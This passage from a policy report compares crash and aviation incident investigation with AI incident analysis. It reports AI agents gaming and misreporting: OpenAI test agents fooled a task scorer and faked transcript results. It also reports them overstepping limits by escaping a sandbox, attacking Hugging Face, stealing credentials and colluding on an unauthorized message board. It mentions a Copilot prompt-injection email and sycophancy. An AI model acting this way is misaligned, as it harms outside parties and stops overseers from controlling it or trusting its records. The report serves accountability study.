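| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Monthly report of any property damage | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000 |

The longer deadline is reasonable, since a report written within a day may contain little reliable information. Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* describes the changes as an attempt to focus on critical safety information. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* mentions earlier speculation that the government would repeal the order altogether. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies that underreport.

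Companies can keep parts of a report from the public by claiming confidentiality for the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). NHTSA still sees all three. Without them, an outsider can learn that a car hit a cyclist at a certain time and place, but not how it happened or whether the same software had done it before. MAUDE is more open in this respect because it includes the manufacturer's narrative.

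The order also depends on which crashes companies learn about. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will hear of many crashes that a competitor without such a connection would miss. This is one reason NHTSA warns against comparing manufacturers by the number of crashes they report. Manufacturers that have the data may still report late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for filing numerous reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

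The order's future depends partly on approval from the White House budget office, which federal agencies need before they can collect information from companies. In March 2026, NHTSA gave notice that it would seek three more years, calling the request an extension of a "currently approved" collection. Two months later, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called it the reinstatement of a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. A lapse could matter because US law generally protects people from penalties for ignoring a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, a response to the proposal, called mandatory reporting essential.

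### What Cruise left out

The most serious known breach of the order involved a report that Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, filed on time. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

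Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met regulators. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate the company's conduct, found that the employees had planned to play the full video without explaining it. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video more than a week after the crash.

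Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out that the car then dragged the pedestrian. A reader would have concluded that a human driver had caused the crash and that the driverless car had braked as well as it could. That was accurate about the first few seconds, but it hid the dangerous decision that Cruise's software made next by itself.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the fines followed in 2024:

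| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 and a deferred prosecution agreement | Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped its driverless service across the country, and in December 2024 General Motors gave up on robotaxis.

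The order gave NHTSA a legal basis for punishing the omission but did not help anyone spot it. Cruise wrote the narrative and held the video, so officials could not tell that the account was incomplete until they obtained the recording. If companies had been required to attach the original video and vehicle data to any report of a serious injury, NHTSA could have checked Cruise's account as soon as it arrived, and leaving out the dragging would have been pointless.

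### Waymo's miles and Waymo's analysis

Even complete crash reports do not show how safe a driverless car is, because the order does not require companies to report how far their cars drove. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, publishes that figure itself. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

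Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the number of crashes it has reported to NHTSA by its own mileage. It compares this with a rate for human drivers in the same cities, which it derives from police crash records and public estimates of traffic. It raises the human rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police. Outsiders can check the crash reports and public records, and can dispute the adjustment, but they have to rely on Waymo for the number of miles.

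Waymo's advantage over human drivers is so large that moderate errors would not erase it. If the company had set the human crash rate twice as high as it should be, its cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes. If it had also missed half of its own injury crashes, the figure would be 28%. There is no evidence of errors that large, and Waymo publishes enough data for researchers to repeat much of the calculation. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of crash reports and also found large reductions. However, some of its authors were Waymo employees, and the mileage data again came from the company.

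Waymo publishes more than it has to, and a less safe competitor could publish nothing. NHTSA could make crash-rate comparisons possible for every company by requiring monthly mileage for each city, type of road and software version, and by checking a sample of the totals against the cars' logs.

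## Aircraft accidents: investigators who take custody of the evidence

After a serious aircraft accident, a public investigator takes custody of the wreckage and the recorders, decides who may examine them and writes the official account. Neither the airline nor the manufacturer controls the evidence, though the manufacturer's engineers usually help under the investigator's direction.

### From the accident to the published report

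The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, sets the international rules in *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where an accident happens normally investigates it, through an authority that must be independent of its aviation regulator. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator of airlines and aircraft manufacturers. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Part 830* covers the duties to notify the NTSB of accidents and preserve evidence, and *Part 831* (2022) covers the NTSB's powers.

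| Step | International rules | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The country of the accident tells the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft | The operator tells the NTSB immediately |
| Preservation | The country of the accident protects the wreckage and photographs anything that might disappear | The operator keeps the wreckage, recordings and maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody, and its internal memos until the NTSB releases it from the duty |
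| Custody | The investigator in charge has unrestricted control of the wreckage and recorders | The NTSB can enter the site, seize evidence and issue subpoenas, and it alone decides how to test the evidence |
| Manufacturer's role | The manufacturer's country sends a representative, and the manufacturer can propose advisers | The NTSB chooses which companies take part |
| Publication | A final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise a progress statement on each anniversary | The NTSB publishes factual reports, then adopts its conclusions at a public meeting |

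In the US, the duty to notify falls on the aircraft's operator, which is usually an airline and has its own reasons to find out whether the aircraft was at fault. This duty also leaves less room for judgement than the FDA's rules on device malfunctions. The operator must report certain events even if nobody was hurt, including a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, and the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays.

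Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly conceals or withholds part of a crashed aircraft, or property that was on board, faces up to ten years in prison. That provision doesn't cover files in a manufacturer's offices, but the NTSB can copy or subpoena those files.

Before publication, the investigating country sends a draft to the other countries involved, which normally have 30 days to comment. The investigator must amend the report to reflect their comments or, if those countries prefer, attach the comments to it. ICAO also recommends letting the manufacturer comment, so the manufacturer can put its disagreement on record but can't block the report. The investigator can't order changes, but a country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to explain what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

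### Why investigators do not decide who is liable

Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. The NTSB names a probable cause, but it doesn't punish anyone or rule on who should pay. Courts and regulators can do that in separate proceedings. ICAO's practical reason for the separation is that people may stop speaking openly to investigators if others can use their statements for purposes unrelated to safety.

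US law bars the use of any part of the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguishes this report, which contains the board's conclusions, from the factual reports its investigators write during the investigation. No statute bars the factual reports from court. An injured passenger could show a jury the investigators' measurements of a broken part, but not the board's opinion of why it broke.

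Litigants can still get the distinction wrong. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation was admissible, but the court struck out the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. A court can order their release only if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial, and it must then limit who hears them.

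These rules make lawsuits more expensive, because victims have to hire experts to prove a cause that the NTSB may already have established. But the victims start with a public file of facts that the defendant did not compile. By contrast, the victims of the Key Largo crash spent more than a year trying to get Tesla's data before a hacker found it for them.

### Manufacturers inside the investigation

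The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, some 2,000 of them in aviation, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It manages this caseload partly by making manufacturers, airlines and parts suppliers "parties" to an investigation. These companies lend technical staff, who join working groups led by the NTSB. Each group's leader writes a factual report, and the parties check it for accuracy. The parties take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report, but they can submit proposed findings, which the NTSB publishes.

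A manufacturer expecting lawsuits has a reason to steer investigators away from a design fault. Without lying, its engineers could suggest one test instead of another, or fail to mention a document that nobody had asked for. Keeping them out of the analysis only partly solves this, because the analysis relies on facts they helped to collect. The arrangement is also lopsided, because the NTSB bars company lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers, but allows engineers who work for a likely defendant.

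Investigators seem to need the manufacturer's help because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. The NTSB has some protection against abuse. Where practicable, a company can't send people who were directly involved in the accident. If it reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the NTSB the results. The NTSB can also expel a party that withholds information, but that threat works only if investigators find out that something is missing.

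The US system is stricter in one respect than the international rules in Annex 13, under which the representative of the manufacturer's country may join discussions of the causes and the manufacturer's advisers may assist.

### The door plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 14,800 feet as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where an emergency exit could go. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed 14 minutes later. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concludes that four bolts meant to secure the plug were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

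Investigators recovered the plug but never found the bolts. Several of the bolt holes were undamaged, which suggests that they were empty when the plug tore away. Boeing's engineers helped to explain how the plug had stayed on for 154 flights, although their findings did not favour the company. The engineers estimated the forces on the plug during recent flights and calculated that even one of the two lower bolts would have stopped it from moving upward.

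However, two important records were missing. The first was the cockpit audio of the blowout. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and Alaska's manual told crews to stop it after an accident, if possible, by pulling a circuit breaker. The crew had roughly an hour and three quarters after landing before the recorder would start to erase that audio, but nobody pulled the breaker in time. The audio that investigators recovered began more than an hour after the aircraft landed.

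The flight data recorder, which stores readings such as altitude, had kept data from the whole flight, so the NTSB still found the cause despite the loss. But the pilots and cabin crew had struggled to hear one another over the rushing air, and investigators had to reconstruct those exchanges mainly from what the crew remembered.

The second missing record was a "removal record", which Boeing's procedures required whenever someone disturbed a finished part and which would have led to an inspection after the part went back. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets beside the plug. Boeing staff had to open the plug so that mechanics from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could replace the rivets, but nobody created a removal record. The plug was opened on 18 September and closed the next day without its bolts. None of the workers who gave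 statements or interviews said they knew who had opened it or finally closed it.

Investigators might have answered the question from security video, but Boeing kept it for only 30 days, and the accident happened 108 days after the plug was closed. They relied instead on emails, timecards, entry logs and text messages. One text, sent at about 6:39 pm on 19 September, included a photograph of the closed plug with three of the four bolt positions empty and the fourth out of view. The NTSB could not use its legal powers to obtain a record that nobody had made or a video that Boeing had already deleted, and it was partly luck that an employee had taken a picture.

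Boeing also broke the rules for parties. At a media briefing in June 2024, an executive said "we know the move crew closed the plug", referring to the workers who prepare aircraft to leave the factory. Two days later the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering. At a hearing that August, the executive agreed that the interviews had not identified who closed the plug on 19 September. Critics of the party system would expect this kind of influence, but it did not last, because the NTSB had done its own interviews and could correct the claim in public.

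The final report came out in June 2025, after nearly 18 months. It attributes the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and lists the FAA's ineffective supervision of Boeing as a contributing factor. The FAA would have found it much harder to reach the second conclusion if it had investigated itself.

In May 2024, while the investigation was under way, Congress passed the FAA Reauthorization Act, which requires airliners to carry voice recorders that keep the last 25 hours of sound and gives operators six years to replace older ones. In its report, the NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation that the FAA require 25-hour recorders on every aircraft that must carry both a voice and a data recorder. It also asked the FAA to make operators write procedures for crews and ground staff to save the recording. A 25-hour recorder gives people much more time to notice that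 nobody pulled the circuit breaker, but someone still has to stop the recorder before it records over the accident.

### Near misses reported in confidence

Investigators learn only of events that somebody reports. A pilot who misreads an instruction and narrowly avoids another aircraft may be the only person who knows why it happened, and may say nothing for fear of losing a licence. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States have been able to report such mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, the US space agency, runs the system because NASA has no power to punish the people who report. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database.

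Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the reports as evidence in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes, which the system does not cover. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it generally won't fine the person or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional and they reported it to NASA within ten days. This second protection doesn't apply to people who have broken the rules in the previous five years or whose mistake shows they are unqualified.

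A similar system for AI could collect near misses from engineers who saw a model do something dangerous in testing, or from nurses who caught a bad recommendation in time. It would be especially useful in the EU, where the AI Act doesn't cover near misses. But aviation's system works because the FAA can take away a pilot's licence and can promise not to in exchange for a report. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear being fired or sued for revealing company secrets, so they would need protection from their employers.

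### What an AI accident board could investigate

Lawmakers could create an equivalent of the NTSB for AI, for example by amending the EU's AI Act. An independent board would learn of a serious incident at once, order the provider and deployer to preserve their records, and take its own copy. The provider's engineers would help interpret the data, and the board would publish its findings without deciding who was liable. After the Cruise crash in San Francisco, such a board could have demanded the full video on the first day.

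The AI board could not investigate every incident. If an AI service handled a billion conversations a week and one in a million went seriously wrong, that company alone would have 52,000 incidents a year, about 20 times the NTSB's caseload. Aviation investigators already ration their effort, since ICAO lets them decide how far to investigate based on what they expect to learn. The AI board could likewise choose a few deaths, near-disasters and recurring failures. But to choose well, it would need fairly complete reports of the other incidents, and it would probably depend on providers for many of them.

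AI incidents also leave no wreckage. The door plug landed where anyone could find it and bore marks that Boeing could not edit, whereas a chatbot's deployment data may be only on the provider's servers. Annex 13 has begun to address a similar problem. Since 26 November 2026 it has covered certain remotely piloted aircraft, and the evidence that investigators control includes the pilot's ground station, the data link and any associated recordings. A law for AI could similarly give investigators control of deployment data.

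Seizing an AI provider's servers would be harder than locking a wreck in a hangar, because it could cut off millions of customers. The board would usually have to accept a copy of the evidence instead. It would need some way to check that the copy was complete, since a company's own search can miss things, as Tesla's missed the Key Largo snapshot.

AI incidents can also take longer to discover than crashes. An airline usually knows at once that its aircraft has crashed, so a duty to preserve evidence can begin then. A family may learn only months after a death that the person had been confiding in a chatbot, and by then the provider may have deleted the conversation and retired the model, much as Boeing had deleted its video. A preservation duty that began with the report would come too late, so providers would have to keep some records routinely, before anyone knew which ones mattered.

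Privacy is a bigger problem in AI investigations than in aviation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that monitoring individual requests to an AI model affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring the model's training does not. Annex 13 offers a partial answer. Investigators can listen to a cockpit recording, but countries must keep the audio from the public, and the report may include only the parts of the transcript that matter to the analysis. An AI board could treat conversations the same way. But pilots know that the recorder is running, and it mostly captures them at work. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, often from home, and some of what they say concerns other people who never agreed to any recording. The board should therefore have access only to conversations connected with a particular incident, which would rule out searching everyone's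 chats for signs of trouble.

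## Chatbot injury lawsuits and OpenAI's July 2026 agent incident

An AI accident board could demand a company's records only if it knew which ones to ask for. Two sets of events suggest what the board would need. In lawsuits over OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, families have tried to prove harm with whatever conversations they could recover. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then let outside researchers read much of the raw record.

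### The records needed to diagnose an AI failure

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from the methods that aviation uses to analyse human error. They divide the causes of an AI failure into three kinds:

- System factors are present before anyone uses the product. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation) and the code that connects the model to its tools.
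- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the AI does, such as overlooking a warning or choosing a bad plan. The term does not imply that the AI thinks like a person.

A single failure often involves all three. In 2025 researchers reported that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. The email was a contextual factor, and Copilot's failure to filter it was a system factor. The cognitive error may have been that Copilot mistook the hidden text for the user's request, or that it identified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices left out the details Ezell and colleagues needed to tell which error had occurred.

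They identify three kinds of record that would help:

| Record | Contents | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt, user's messages, material the model read, its written reasoning, answers and actions, filter results, times | What the model received and did | The provider, though users and deployers may have parts |
| System documentation and access | Model version, settings, training methods, logs of changes, a way to run the same model again | Whether the fault was built in, and when it appeared | The provider |
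| Tool information | What each tool could do, its permissions, its errors, its state before and after | Whether a tool misled the model or gave it too much power | The provider, deployer, user or tool's owner |

The written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat. But it is imperfect evidence because it does not always match the reasoning behind the model's answer, according to research cited by Ezell and colleagues.

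A conversation transcript contains only part of the first row. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A user who asked about baseball and got a paragraph about South Africa would see the question and the answer, which fit at least three explanations. Someone might have told Grok in its system prompt to discuss the subject, its training might have gone wrong, or a search tool might have supplied posts about South Africa.

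xAI blamed a change to the system prompt. To check this, an investigator would need the full log, which includes the prompt, and a change log showing when the wording changed. The investigator could then put the same question to the same version of Grok with and without the new wording. If Grok stopped mentioning South Africa once the wording was gone, xAI's explanation would be very likely. If it carried on, deleting a sentence would not fix the problem, and xAI might have to retrain the model.

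Even the provider can struggle to find a cause. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and OpenAI could say only that together they might have caused the problem. An outsider with a thousand flattering transcripts could not have worked this out without a list of the changes.

Under Ezell and colleagues' proposal, an ordinary incident report would name the exact model version and the tools, and include redacted logs. The company would keep the complete logs for investigators who asked for them, and keep them longer for risky uses such as financial decisions. In 2025 Anthropic, another AI developer, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they broke its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved customers opt out of storage altogether.

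### What families could recover from ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Because they had these conversations, they had far more evidence than most people in their position.

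But the phone held no record of how OpenAI had trained the model or what its safety filters had done. The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation technology flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. In an amended complaint that October, they also alleged that before Adam died, OpenAI had relaxed its instructions to the model about suicidal users. To link that change to a particular answer, they would need OpenAI's change logs and, ideally, a rerun like the one described for Grok.

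In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it. OpenAI also said the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Both accounts may be accurate but incomplete, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous answers in between. Sealing the transcripts protects a dead teenager's privacy, but it leaves the public with only the excerpts and counts that each side chose.

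OpenAI also wanted evidence from the family. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the company had asked for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, along with any videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this harassment. A company accused of causing a death has a legitimate reason to look for other causes, and friends may know things that are not in the chats. But the request was very broad, and such demands could deter other families from suing.

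Some families cannot get the full conversations. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions that she was plotting against him. Soelberg had posted videos of some of his chats online, but according to the lawsuit OpenAI refused to give the estate the full history. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT recognises distress. The estate was seeking another person's chats, which put it in much the same position as the victims of the Key Largo crash, who did not own the car. A chatbot user may have good reasons for not wanting relatives to read the chats, but keeping them private can also deny evidence to the family of someone the user killed.

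Relatives may also be unable to recover deleted chats. ChatGPT users can download their own history, and relatives with an unlocked phone can read what is there. But if the user deleted a chat or used a temporary chat, which leaves no visible history, the relatives have to rely on OpenAI's copy. OpenAI normally deletes that copy within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it.

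In May 2025 a federal judge hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users, and the duty to keep new chats ended that September. A deleted conversation from July 2025 may therefore still exist, while one from a year later probably doesn't, so whether a family can find out what a chatbot told a relative may depend on an unrelated copyright case.

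Families also see only one user's conversations, while OpenAI can search all users' conversations for the same problem, a form of active surveillance that no outsider can match in scale. In October 2025, for example, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. The figure does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, since many may have turned to it because they were already in crisis.

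### State lawsuits over ChatGPT

In September 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Bloomberg that he was "encouraged" by a conversation with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Raine lawsuit and other reports of harm to children. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) also reports that he found the company responsive. Other states sued OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman on 1 June 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Its complaint, which runs to more than 80 pages, seeks damages, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

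Florida is suing OpenAI, accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and concealing serious risks from the public, including children (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Chat transcripts like the Raines' can show that ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer, but the state would need emails, test results or witnesses to show that OpenAI knew about the danger beforehand.

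Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for younger users and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules. A state can use discovery to request internal documents and many users' chats, so it could look for patterns that no single family could see. The state would still depend on OpenAI to search its own systems properly, as the Key Largo plaintiffs depended on Tesla.

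### Who detected the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The agents running on these models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, and OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone. Many got out, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

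Hugging Face detected the attack, but OpenAI had received several warnings that its agents were misbehaving. The dates come mainly from a technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff trace it to the security test, but the on-call team advises that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal server, and takes it offline. |
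| 7 July | OpenAI resumes security testing. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose AI was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents' activity on its own systems. |
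| 20 July | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacts the company, which has already replaced two of them. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally", which a reader could easily take to mean that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI explained in its later report that the alert of 19 July came six days after the attack had ended and concerned separate activity on its own systems. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

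OpenAI deserves some credit for making the connection. Its staff contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials before they knew the two companies were investigating the same incident, so they might have found the link even without the public announcement. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment when OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. But OpenAI had seen agents misusing its systems weeks earlier, and it acknowledges that some of those signs could have led to a faster response.

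### What Hugging Face's own records added

Unlike the family of a ChatGPT user, Hugging Face had its own detailed record of what the AI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Its monitoring software had used AI to pick out suspicious signals, and its staff then used AI to reconstruct the attack and identify the stolen credentials in hours, when this would normally have taken days.

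Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Victims may need AI to investigate an AI attack quickly, but few have Hugging Face's staff or computers.

Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from the log. When it disclosed the attack, it did not know which model had driven the agents, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards removed. OpenAI had records of the agents but did not know that they had attacked Hugging Face. The two investigations were linked by the credentials, which appeared in both. Hugging Face had also recorded the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used to store files.

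This made it much harder for OpenAI to give an incomplete account of the attack. If OpenAI had left out an important action inside Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face could have checked the account against its own log. Nobody outside OpenAI had a comparable record of what the agents did on OpenAI's systems, or why they did it.

### What METR could examine

OpenAI controlled when most of the remaining details came out. A few days after its announcement, AI executives were publicly asking for more information, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing, according to Fortune (2026). The company promised a technical report and invited in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

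Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI did not pay METR, but supplied about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. The researchers interviewed nine OpenAI staff and received two main sets of records:

- About 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, with the agents' written reasoning unredacted.
- A copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, containing more than 70,000 messages and files.

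OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that the collection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, some of which were also in the first set. To check what was missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the message board and checked whether the transcripts included the agents that had written them. They estimated that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages and captured a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. An AI accident board could use the same method on a provider's logs if it had two records of the same events.

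Access to the agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI first said that the models wanted the solutions to their test, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, so they could not succeed honestly. Hugging Face's log could show which files the agents took, but only the agents' own messages and reasoning suggested why they wanted them. This matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not stop agents from trying to fool the scorer.

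### The limits METR described

Some of the evidence was unreliable because the agents had tampered with it. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, in which the recorded output did not come from the command the agent appeared to have run. METR found only small tests of this technique and no sign that agents had hidden anything important, but it could not rule out more skilful tampering. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had also gained control of a system that hosted it. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have changed the messages significantly.

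The researchers also had too much material to read themselves. A single transcript could run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model sometimes overlooked data or described misconduct too charitably, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the researchers. They checked what they could by hand. Using another company's model would have reduced the conflict of interest, but would have required either sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor or running the model on site.

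The researchers also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and cut off access even for its own researchers. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it prevented the kind of rerun that Ezell and colleagues recommend. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so a later investigator could in principle repeat the conditions of the test.

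The most important limit on the investigation was its scope, which METR and OpenAI agreed on. It covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the agents' earlier misconduct in training and their later attack on OpenAI's systems.

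METR could study in detail what Ezell and colleagues call contextual factors and cognitive errors, but it had little access to system factors, which OpenAI studied itself. OpenAI attributed the incident to impossible tasks, models that had learned to persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents into the attack. This explanation fits METR's findings, but outsiders cannot check what OpenAI found in its training records. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed a broader kind of investigation that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test the planned fixes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

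OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's published report, except the general scope and terms of METR's work. It limited that version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR stated that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR acknowledged that wanting companies to invite researchers in after future incidents had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. An aircraft investigator has less reason to worry about being invited back, because Boeing can't refuse to let the NTSB investigate the next accident. METR's report is still much better evidence than a company's account alone, because it contains findings that embarrass OpenAI and readers can see most of the restrictions that shaped it.

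### California's lawsuit

In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). By then OpenAI had been repairing its systems for two weeks. Wiping an infected machine during repairs can destroy evidence, but OpenAI says it preserved some of the affected material.

The letter may have protected the remaining evidence, but the states knew little about what had happened. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, when the model had escaped from an internal test.

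California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November it sued OpenAI under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. Whether OpenAI also had to report the incident under state AI law is a separate question.

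The complaint's most important allegation about disclosure is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed roughly two thirds of them. The number alone does not show how serious the cases were, since an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that attacked another company might each count as one case. A regulator would need a description of every case to judge whether OpenAI had disclosed the worst ones.

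California says it could not get those descriptions. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents". According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

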